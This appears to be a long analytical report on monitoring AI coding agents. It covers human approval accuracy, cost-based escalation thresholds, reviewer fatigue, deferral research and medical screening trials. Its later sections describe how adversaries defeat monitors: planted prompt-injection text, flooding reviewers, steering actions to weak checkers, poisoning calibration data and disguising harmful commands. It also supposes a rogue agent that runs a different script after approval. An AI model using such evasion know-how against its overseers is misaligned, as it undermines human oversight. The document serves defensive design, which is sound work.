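Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Auto mode judged the same commands.

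| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed, rejecting only 5% of those compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. If a tester had checked everything that auto mode allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

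The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. So sending people fewer requests would not be enough if it only restored the early rate.

These results have several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a deletion. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked in this study. The testers had to check ordinary requests with no sign of which ones deserved attention, whereas a monitor that escalates a few actions could include the reason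 for each. The gap is too large to dismiss, but a developer who gets one well-explained question about a production database might do much better than 13.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

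### Single permissions and whole plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of requests for a single permission but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

Neither the 97% approval rate for single requests nor the 39% rejection rate for plans measures how well people detect danger. Most single requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and users can reject a plan because it is slow, ugly or aimed at the wrong problem. Still, the rejection rate shows that people read plans and have opinions about them, while the approval rate is little evidence that they do the same with single requests.

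One explanation is that a plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, while the user is already deciding what should happen. A permission request interrupts other work to show a command. This suggests asking the user about an action's effect where possible. For the force-push, the request could be "Replace the shared branch? This removes two commits by a colleague", with the command underneath. An agent could also put all its irreversible steps into one plan, so the user makes one decision instead of ten.

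However, approving a plan doesn't authorise steps that the plan never mentioned, so the monitor still has to compare each action with what the user approved. A vague plan would lead to more of the mistakes about consent that auto mode already makes. The rejection rates also don't show whether people would notice a dangerous step more often in a plan than in a single request. Finding out would require an experiment like the one with the testers.

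Users also opt out of reviewing actions. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, often one that covers any Python command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. If a monitor sends too many requests, users may stop reviewing them altogether.

### The cost rule with imperfect reviewers

Suppose again that a miss costs 100, a wrongful block costs 5 and a review costs 1. The reviewer now catches only a share d of the harmful actions, but never blocks a harmless one. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the expected costs are

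allow: 100p  block: 5(1 − p)  review: 1 + 100p(1 − d)

Review is better than allowing when p is above 1/(100d), and better than blocking when p is below 4/(105 − 100d).

| Reviewer's catch rate | Allow below | Block above | Review band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.010 to 0.80 |
| 89% | 0.011 | 0.25 | 0.011 to 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.073 | 0.020 to 0.073 |
| 13.6% | 0.048 | 0.048 | None |

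The 89% and 13.6% rates come from the study above and are only illustrative. The 89% is auto mode's rate, not a person's, and both rates are for clearly dangerous commands, which should be easier to judge than the uncertain ones a monitor would escalate.

With these costs, the band disappears when the catch rate is 21% or lower, so even the testers' early rate of 17% would leave nothing worth reviewing. The monitor should then allow actions below 0.048 and block the rest, as if it had no reviewer. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the band would return only if the cost of a review were below 0.65.

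A small drop in the reviewer's accuracy lowers the upper threshold a lot. For an action scored 0.5, such as the force-push, review by someone who catches 89% has an expected loss of 6.5 (1 for the review and 5.5 for misses), while blocking has an expected loss of 2.5. Review is better only if the catch rate is above 97%. A user might be that reliable when answering a direct question about the shared branch, since the answer depends on what the user wants, but would not be when clicking through a queue of commands.

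Severity also affects the thresholds differently when reviewers make mistakes. With a perfect reviewer, the loss from a miss affects only the lower threshold. But if the reviewer catches only 89% of harmful actions, raising that loss to 10,000, as for deleting a live database with no backup, lowers the upper threshold from 0.25 to 0.0036. If there is a 1% chance that the deletion is harmful, allowing it has an expected loss of 100, reviewing it 12 and blocking it about 5. An unreliable review is therefore a poor safeguard for the actions that could do the most harm, which contradicts the common advice to send anything irreversible to a person.

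Auto mode's rule against sending code or secrets to an outside destination fits this reasoning. Auto mode never approves these actions, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. But wrongly blocking an action can also do serious harm, as in the earlier example of a fix during an outage. If that harm is 20 and the harm from a miss is 100, sending the action to a reviewer who catches 89% of dangerous actions is better than blocking it up to a 0.61 probability that it is dangerous.

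### How often someone gets interrupted

A low escalation rate can still produce many interruptions, because agents take many actions. If a monitor escalates 1% of actions at random, 87% of 200-action sessions will interrupt someone at least once (1 − 0.99^200), with an average of two interruptions per session. At a rate of 0.1%, 18% of these sessions will interrupt someone.

Real escalations tend to cluster in fewer sessions, without changing the total, because one unclear instruction may make an agent uncertain several times. Much lower rates are possible. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the agent stopped to ask the user after three of 10,000 actions, a rate that would interrupt about 6% of 200-action sessions.

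For a central review team, the total number of requests matters more than the share of sessions. If a company's developers ran 2,000 such sessions a day, the team would receive 4,000 requests a day at 1%. If each took two minutes, answering them would take 133 hours, a full day's work for about 17 people, and the agents would have to wait for the answers.

### When more review lets more harm through

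*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated reviewers who get worse as they review more actions. The simulation used 125 actions by coding agents, many of them ambiguous or disguised. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or a block. A language model and a set of fixed rules gave each action a risk score, and every action that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer.

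The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action it reviews until it reaches a set number of reviews, called its capacity. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan chose this curve and did not measure it. The next table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through because the monitor allowed them or the reviewer approved them.

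| Capacity (reviews) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two thirds of the actions. As Turan acknowledges, this follows directly from the assumed curve, and no people took part. The best escalation rate also depends on the test set. About two thirds of these actions were dangerous, so this result is weak evidence for the best rate in a setting where one action in 100 is harmful.

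The testers' measured rates give a rough estimate of how many harmful actions reviewers would catch at a more realistic rate of harm. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful. The estimate divides these actions into 50 sessions of 200 and assumes that reviewers catch 17% of harmful actions during their first 50 requests in a session and 5% afterwards. If they review everything, they catch an average of 8%, or eight harmful actions. If they review only the 684 actions that score at least 0.5, or about 7% of the total, they get about 14 requests per session and stay at the early rate. They then catch 17% of the 90 harmful actions in that group, or about 15, which is almost twice as many as when they review everything.

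The same example also shows that inattentive reviewers add little. Blocking all 684 actions would stop 90 harmful ones but also wrongly block 594 harmless ones. With the loss values used here, the total loss would be about 4,000, compared with about 9,200 if the actions were sent to inattentive reviewers.

### Deferral rules that track the reviewer

A fixed review band doesn't adjust for how many requests a reviewer has already handled that day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, propose a system called FALCON that decides whether the person or the AI should answer each case, based on the input and the number of cases the person has already handled. They train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer and penalties that keep the person's total workload within chosen limits.

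The person in these experiments is simulated. Accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after n cases = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(n − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. With a peak of 0.9, a base of 0.45, k = 0.1 and m = 75, accuracy is 87% after 50 cases, 68% after 75 and 48% after 100. These parameter values are within the ranges used for CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 categories. The AI classifier was right on 65% of those images, so this person would be more accurate than the AI for about the first 77 cases and less accurate after that.

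FALCON was more accurate than four methods that ignore fatigue, at every level of coverage and on all four image datasets. It also did well with fatigue curves not used in training, although these came from the same family as the training curves. The tests' weakness is that the simulated person's accuracy depends only on workload. A tired radiologist may still recognise an obvious tumour, but the simulated person is as likely to get an easy image wrong as a hard one. The simulated person also never recovers during a session, so the tests can't measure the value of a break.

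An action monitor could use the same idea without measuring anyone's tiredness, because it can count the requests it has sent. Under the cost rule, if the reviewer's catch rate falls from 89% to 50%, the band narrows from 0.011–0.25 to 0.020–0.073. Actions between 0.073 and 0.25 should then be blocked, not allowed, until someone fresh is available. (The next section covers attackers who flood reviewers on purpose.)

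Reviewers also differ in what they know and how much time they have. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present DeCCaF, which assigns cases to a team in three steps:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that each case is fraudulent.
2. A second model predicts how likely each person is to be right about each case. It needs only one person's past decision per case, which is what most organisations have.
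3. A solver assigns a whole batch of cases at once, to get the best expected result without exceeding anyone's capacity.

Assigning a batch of cases together can be better than picking the best available person for each case in turn. Suppose a database engineer has time for only one of two cases and would be right 95% of the time on either. A colleague would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. Picking in turn gives the engineer the first case and the colleague the second, for an average of 1.55 right answers. Swapping them raises the average to 1.85.

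Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier each handling about a tenth of the alerts. They report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. Their most relevant cost setting counts a missed fraud as about 18 wrongful rejections, close to the ratio of 20 used here. In that setting, DeCCaF reduced the cost by 15% compared with random assignment when there were few alerts, and by 9% when there were more.

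The predictions were less reliable when misses were weighted even more heavily. When a missed fraud counted as much as 88 wrongful rejections, the second model was worse than chance at predicting when an analyst would be right, and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment in one of the two tests with that ratio. The method also requires cases to wait for a batch, which works for bank account applications but usually not for an agent in the middle of a task.

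Alves and colleagues point out that the system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record then looks worse than another analyst's. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which makes comparisons fairer and supplies new training data.

### Who can settle which doubt

The catch rate d depends on both the person and the question they are asked. For example, a user may be the only reliable judge of what they meant but a poor judge of what a database command does.

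| Cause of the doubt | Example | Who can settle it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear permission | Force-push after "clean up the PR" | The user | Do you want to overwrite the shared branch? |
| Unclear rule | Posting a debugging script to a public site | The owner of the data policy | Does a script like this count as confidential? |
| Technical doubt | An unfamiliar command that restructures a live database | A database engineer | Can this lose data, and can we undo it? |
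| Missing facts | Script with hidden contents | A program that reads the file; an expert if doubt remains | What does the script do? |

Sending an uncertain action to the wrong person can lead to a wrong decision. An engineer can confirm that a force-push will work as described, but not that the user wants it. A user may want a script posted publicly without having the authority to publish it. Some actions need answers from two people, and one person's approval shouldn't count as the other's.

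A user's answer about one branch may not apply to the next. Questions about policy may take longer to answer, but the policy owner's answer can become a written rule that prevents many later escalations. While waiting for either kind of answer, the monitor can block the action and let the agent continue with other parts of the task.

Disagreement between reviewers is often a sign that the question belongs to a policy owner. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. The measure of agreement was kappa:

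kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The three roles had a kappa of 0.52, which is usually called moderate agreement. The pragmatic role considered 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious role only 45, so the outcome of at least 42 actions would have depended on which of the two reviewed them.

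The 0.52 is not an estimate of how much human reviewers disagree, because one model played all three roles and was instructed to make them differ. But people do disagree more on uncertain cases, as they did in the earlier test of a cascade of language-model judges. If reviewers disagree about how much risk to accept, adding more of them only produces a vote, and someone with authority still has to choose the level.

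### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have tested ways of sharing work between people and AI more thoroughly than software companies have. Konuk, Welch and colleagues studied referral by uncertainty in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, using the judgements of 66 doctors. A classifier examined ultrasound images of ovarian tumours, kept the cases it was most certain about and referred the rest to a doctor. The researchers counted the errors made by both the classifier and the doctors.

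Every combination did better than the doctors or the classifier alone, as long as the share of cases referred was well chosen. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the joint system improved the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cancers found, by about 4% and used 75% less of the doctors' time. But referring too many cases made the results worse. The doctors did better than the classifier on cases where its uncertainty was high and worse where it was low, so extra referrals replaced right answers with wrong ones. Fatigue can't explain the decline, because the doctors had judged the images beforehand.

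This directly supports sending uncertain cases to people, but Konuk and colleagues chose the best share of referrals on the same data they used to measure the results, which favours the joint system. They also didn't compare referral by uncertainty with referral by risk.

A randomised Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested allocating human readers by risk rather than by uncertainty. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the European standard, or by one or two depending on an AI system's score. As Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the system rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations expected at each level. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two.

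An analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why this made sense:

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The top group made up 7% of examinations but contained 85% of the cancers found. If the second radiologist had instead read the middle of the ranking, such as scores 5 and 6, almost all of those examinations would have been of healthy women. This matches the earlier calculation that routing by the median fails when harm is rare.

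In the full trial, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The final results, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, include the cancers that appeared between screenings:

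| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last difference could be due to chance, but the result still showed that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance. So using a good risk score to direct human effort can reduce that effort by nearly half without a loss of safety.

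The trial doesn't show that the allocation itself increased cancer detection. The AI system also marked suspicious areas on images with scores of 8 to 10, and the radiologists could see the risk scores. Either could explain the extra detections. Every examination also had at least one human reader, whereas an action monitor allows most actions without human review.

The radiologists behaved very differently from Anthropic's testers. They were told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they called back only 39%. They were specialists doing their normal work, and one in 14 examinations in the high-risk group contained a cancer, so careful reading was often worthwhile. Lång and colleagues also deliberately showed them the risk scores, expecting radiologists to miss fewer cancers if they knew how common cancer was in a group. A monitor could also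 show reviewers its risk score and its reason for escalating, although reviewers might then rely on the score too much.

Radiologists in the trial who were uncertain about an image could send it to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. This happened for 3.8% of examinations with AI support and 3.7% without. Since both groups had these meetings and neither used the AI system's uncertainty to assign readers, the trial can't show whether adding that signal would have helped radiologists find more cancers.

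## How an adversary can exploit each signal

Most of the error rates so far come from cases where no one was trying to fool the monitor. An adversary looks for actions that the monitor misjudges and uses those. A 5% miss rate on ordinary harmful actions is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate under attack.

### Who the adversary may be

An outsider can plant text where the agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a code repository. The planted text can change what the agent does, and can also reach a monitor that reads tool outputs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* summarises a classification of such attacks into six types, one of which targets the person supervising the agent through misleading summaries, approval fatigue and the habit of trusting automated output.

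A user can be the adversary when the agent works for someone else. For example, a customer might want a company's support agent to issue a refund that isn't due. Monitors treat the user's words as evidence of permission, so this adversary can write false evidence directly. The monitor needs information about what each user has the authority to approve.

The agent itself may pursue goals that its operator didn't intend. *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company is planning for this possibility. The agent has the most control of the three adversaries because it chooses the actions and their order and can see which ones the monitor blocks. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the monitor, which prevents the agent from arguing for its actions but leaves the rest of its control in place.

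### What each signal exposes

| Signal | Failure | Cost to the adversary | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | A harmful action scores below the "allow" threshold | Finding a disguise that lowers the score | Fixed rules, random audits |
| Uncertainty that is too low | The monitor is confidently wrong, so nobody checks its verdict | Finding a disguise that also leaves the monitor sure | Fixed rules, random audits |
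| Uncertainty that is too high | Harmless actions fill the review queue, and a tired reviewer approves a harmful one | Low: many actions that look unclear | Limits per source, alarms for surges, blocking when review is unavailable |
| Any signal that selects the checker | A harmful action goes to the checker least able to judge it | Learning where each checker is weak | Robust training, choosing the checker by type of action |

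A disguised action can get past an uncertainty signal as well as a risk score. If a disguised deletion gets a risk score of 0.03 and the monitor is sure of its verdict, both rules allow it. A designer can escalate actions when either signal crosses its threshold, so that the adversary has to evade both. If a disguise evades the risk threshold in 20% of attempts and the monitor is confident in half of those, the combined rule lowers the adversary's success rate from 20% to 10%. But the adversary can then fill the review queue with actions that trigger either signal.

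An adversary can flood the review queue under either signal, because a risk score with a review band also sends actions to review. Only a rule that allows or blocks every action without review has no queue to flood, and even then an adversary can exploit false alarms. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make safeguards block legitimate requests.

Raising a monitor's uncertainty is probably easier than raising its risk score, because a harmless action only has to look unclear, not dangerous. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) points out that the adversary doesn't need to know the right verdict.

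### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

An adversary can ruin an uncertainty signal without causing any extra errors. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) made tiny changes to images that lowered an image classifier's confidence in its right answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing the answers.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the area under one classifier's risk-coverage curve rose from 0.07 to 0.46 while its accuracy stayed at 76.01%, so a designer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the change. The signal had become worse than random ranking, which would give an area of about 0.24.

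Other ways of measuring confidence also failed. An attacker with full access to SelectiveNet, a classifier trained to decline uncertain cases, raised its error rate on the images it accepted from 0.1% to 8%. Averaging five models helped somewhat, raising the area under the curve from 0.06 to between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on how closely the attacker's own models resembled the five.

Language models are harder to attack in this way because words, unlike pixels, can't change by imperceptible amounts. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower models' stated confidence by rewording questions while keeping their meaning. Most of their tests used older models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

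Replacing words with synonyms lowered stated confidence by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The attack worked on 29% of questions, lowering confidence on those by an average of 18.5 points. Unlike the attack on images, it also changed answers, including 22% of those that had been right. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tested did little or made matters worse.

How the prompt asked for confidence made a large difference. When GPT-3.5 gave a single confidence figure with each answer to a set of yes/no questions, its average confidence fell only from 96.3% to 95.6%. When it also gave a figure for each step of its reasoning, the average fell from 85% to 71%.

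These attacks pushed confidence down, which is useful for flooding. An adversary who wants a model to be confidently wrong may only need to get it to reach the wrong verdict, because many models are already overconfident. In *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Rephrasing the question or asking the models to state their confidence gave little or no improvement over asking the same question repeatedly.

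Biéchy and colleagues put harmless questions into unusual formats, which made the answers vary more. The best format cut calibration error by an average of 16% compared with repeated sampling, while the best existing method cut it by 3%. The results suggest that changing a text's format can change a monitor's measured uncertainty even when the content stays the same.

### Conformal thresholds under attack

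A conformal bound on the miss rate holds only if new harmful actions resemble the calibration cases, and an adversary has an incentive to choose actions that don't. Suppose a designer uses 199 harmful cases to set a threshold with a 5% miss rate. If an adversary finds a disguise that always keeps the score below the threshold, the monitor will miss every action that uses it. Collecting more ordinary cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

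According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that standard conformal prediction loses its coverage when an adversary slightly changes the input. They proposed a robust version that adds random noise to the input and adjusts the threshold. Yan and colleagues later made the resulting prediction sets smaller, which for a monitor would mean fewer escalations.

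These methods assume a limit on what the adversary can change. Suppose the permitted changes can lower a risk score by at most 0.15, and the ordinary "allow" threshold is 0.2. The monitor should then allow only actions that score below 0.05. Any harmful action that would have scored at least 0.2 without the changes will still score at least 0.05, so the 5% bound holds. As a result, harmless actions that score between 0.05 and 0.2 now go to review.

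Such a limit is hard to set for an agent's actions. Changing one character in a command can make it delete the live database instead of a test one, and an agent can often do the same harm with a completely different script.

An adversary might also tamper with the calibration data. If they relabeled the ten lowest-scoring of the 199 harmful cases as "safe", the threshold would move from the tenth-lowest of the original 199 scores to the 19th-lowest, and the expected miss rate would rise from 5% to 9.5%. Scholten and Günnemann's 2025 method protects against poisoned training data by dividing the data among several models and combining their predictions. This limits the influence of each planted example, but each model learns from less data.

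### Steering a case to the weaker checker

In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attacked a system that sends each image to a classifier or to one of three simulated experts. One expert was reliable on only a few categories. The attack changed the images slightly to affect where the system sent them, while the classifier and experts still judged the originals.

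| | Standard system | Robust system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy when the attack disrupts the choice of checker | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy when the attack steers images to the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Montreuil and colleagues trained the robust system to keep its choices stable under small changes. Its accuracy is 5.8 points lower on ordinary images and 51.4 points higher on steered ones, so it is more accurate overall only if more than about 10% of images are steered. But if an error on a steered image does 20 times as much damage as an ordinary error, the robust system's errors do less total damage once more than about 0.6% of images are steered.

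Systems that choose between language models have a similar weakness. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found that adding text to a query could make such systems send any query to the expensive model without making the answers worse. Filters that look for unnatural text didn't reliably catch the added text. *RerouteGuard* (2026) adds that an adversary could steer a query to a weaker or less secure model.

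For an action monitor, the weaker checker may be a person with the wrong expertise. If a force-push looks like a technical question, it may go to an engineer instead of the user. A model that predicts delegation value can be manipulated in the same way. A designer can reduce the risk by choosing the checker based on facts that are hard to disguise, such as which tool and resource the action uses, but this loses some of the benefit of predicting which checker would do best on each case.

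### Flooding the reviewers

Flooding people with approval requests is an established attack on login systems. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes "push bombing", in which an attacker repeatedly sends login requests to someone's phone, hoping the person will approve one. With number matching, the person must enter a number shown on the login screen, which makes it harder to approve a request by reflex. A monitor could similarly require a reviewer to type the name of the database that an agent is trying to delete. This takes a few more seconds and won't help if the reviewer has misunderstood the request.

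Turan simulated flooding with the same assumed fatigue curve as in the earlier test of escalation rates. The adversary hides one malicious action behind a series of routine ones. The reviewer can handle 25 reviews before fatigue sets in.

| Routine actions before the malicious one | Chance of approval if the monitor escalates 88% of routine actions | Chance of approval if it escalates 26% |
|---|---|---|
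| 50 | 40% | 0% |
| About 110 | 80% | 10% |
| About 250 | 80% | 80% |

Escalating less delays the failure but does not prevent it. Turan says it gives about twice the headroom. The stated rates imply somewhat more, since the reviewer reaches 25 reviews after about 28 routine actions under the first policy and about 96 under the second, or 3.4 times as many.

The simulation leaves out two things that would help the adversary. It assumes that the monitor always escalates the malicious action, but the second policy's higher risk threshold makes it more likely to allow that action without review. It also uses routine actions as filler. If the adversary could make every filler action look doubtful, both policies would escalate all of them and use up the reviewer's capacity after 25, so a higher threshold protects less against deliberate flooding than against accidental overload.

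*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which escalating selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with human oversight of everything, at the same 1% false-positive rate.

### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

A fixed rule applies whatever the scores are, so manipulating them doesn't help the adversary. For example, a rule could block every deletion of production data unless an authorised person has named the database. If the rule blocks 100 legitimate operations a year, at a loss of 5 each, the total loss is 500 a year. Deleting a live database that has no backup would cause a loss of 10,000, so the rule is worthwhile if it prevents at least one such deletion every 20 years.

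Such rules work best for a short list of severe actions, since reviewing or blocking everything irreversible would stop too much ordinary work. They also depend on recognising the action. A rule that looks for a deletion command won't stop a script that deletes the same data in another way. Turan notes that a gate can protect only against actions that pass through it, and that the strongest version runs the agent without direct access to files, networks or deployment tools. The designer must then build and maintain a controlled route for every legitimate use.

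*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a separate component that issues escalations, so that the agent can't suppress or avoid them. Once a person approves an action, this component carries out exactly that action. Without that restriction, an agent might get approval for a harmless script and then run a different version.

### Limits on escalations and alarms for surges

A limit on escalations per session prevents one session from using up a reviewer's attention. If a reviewer can reliably handle 25 escalations and each session can send at most five, an adversary would need at least five sessions to reach the reviewer's capacity. Once a session reaches its limit, the monitor should block any further doubtful actions, because allowing them would let an adversary avoid review by using up the limit.

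If each session has a limit on escalations, an outsider can stop a user's work by planting text that uses up the limit. Counting escalations only by session can also miss their source. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poisoned file in a code repository can affect later sessions, including those of other developers. A designer could therefore also count escalations by the document the agent had just read.

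*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests responding to a flood of requests by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver.

A surge of doubtful cases can be a warning. If a monitor normally escalates 1% of actions, a session of 200 actions averages two escalations. If escalations were independent, only about one session in 1,000 would have eight or more. A company with 2,000 sessions a day could investigate every such session and expect about two false alarms a day. In practice there would be more, because escalations tend to cluster in a few sessions.

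*Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) gives some evidence that attacks can cause such surges. In its experiments, prompts manipulated to make language models give false answers also raised the models' measured uncertainty, most consistently under one of the attacks. But this kind of alarm won't detect an adversary who proceeds slowly or makes the monitor confidently wrong.

### Blocking when review is unavailable

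An adversary can also overload an automated checker. Zhou and colleagues planted text that made checkers reason for much longer. In one test, a web agent tried ten shopping tasks on a site with the text hidden in it, and the average time per check rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds. They then set a 30-second limit and compared two ways of handling checks that ran out of time.

| | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
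|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, allow after a timeout | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, block after a timeout | 3 of 10 | 34 |

Allowing actions after a timeout let the agent submit a payment without review. Blocking them instead stopped 34 of 55 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the adversary wins in both cases, but an unreviewed payment is worse because it may be impossible to recover, while a user can usually retry a blocked purchase later.

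When no reviewer is available, blocking is the safer default, with exceptions for urgent work such as a fix during an outage. With the losses used earlier, allowing an action with a 2% chance of harm has a lower expected loss than blocking it (2 against 4.9). But if an adversary can make reviewers unavailable, this comparison fails because the actions that follow are more likely to be harmful than their scores suggest.

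An attack on a shared checker can also harm other users. When several agents shared one checker, a single poisoned task reduced throughput by 23% and made the other agents wait about two minutes. Giving each agent its own share of the checker's time would contain the delay but would leave some capacity idle. A more capable checker didn't solve the problem in these tests, and sometimes reasoned for longer.

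### Random audits

A random audit checks some of the actions that the monitor has allowed. Because the selection doesn't depend on either signal, an adversary can't avoid it by manipulating a score. If auditors check a share s of allowed actions and recognise a share d of the harmful ones they see, the chance of finding at least one of h harmful actions is

1 − (1 − s × d)^h

For example, if auditors check 2% of allowed actions and never make a mistake, they have a 0.64 chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful actions (1 − 0.98^50). The next table also shows the results for auditors who recognise half of the harmful actions they check, and for those who recognise only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

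| Harmful actions allowed | Perfect auditors | Auditors who recognise half | Auditors who recognise 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 13% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% | 34% |

Audits are therefore good at finding a disguise that an adversary uses repeatedly but likely to miss a single catastrophic action. They also happen after the action, so they can't prevent the first harm. Once an audit finds a disguise, the designer can search past records for it and add a rule against it.

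The auditing work grows in proportion to the share of actions checked. At a 2% audit rate, a company whose monitor allows 400,000 actions a day would have to audit 8,000 of them. Raising the chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful actions from 64% to 95% would take an audit rate of 5.8%, or about 23,000 actions a day. An automated auditor could make this practical, but it should differ from the monitor, since a copy would probably miss the same disguised actions.

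Designers can also audit the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends adding known-bad cases to the approval queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 in the morning but only 8 of 20 in the afternoon, the monitor should send them fewer requests later in the day. The test cases take up reviewing time, and the system must never run them, even if a reviewer approves them.
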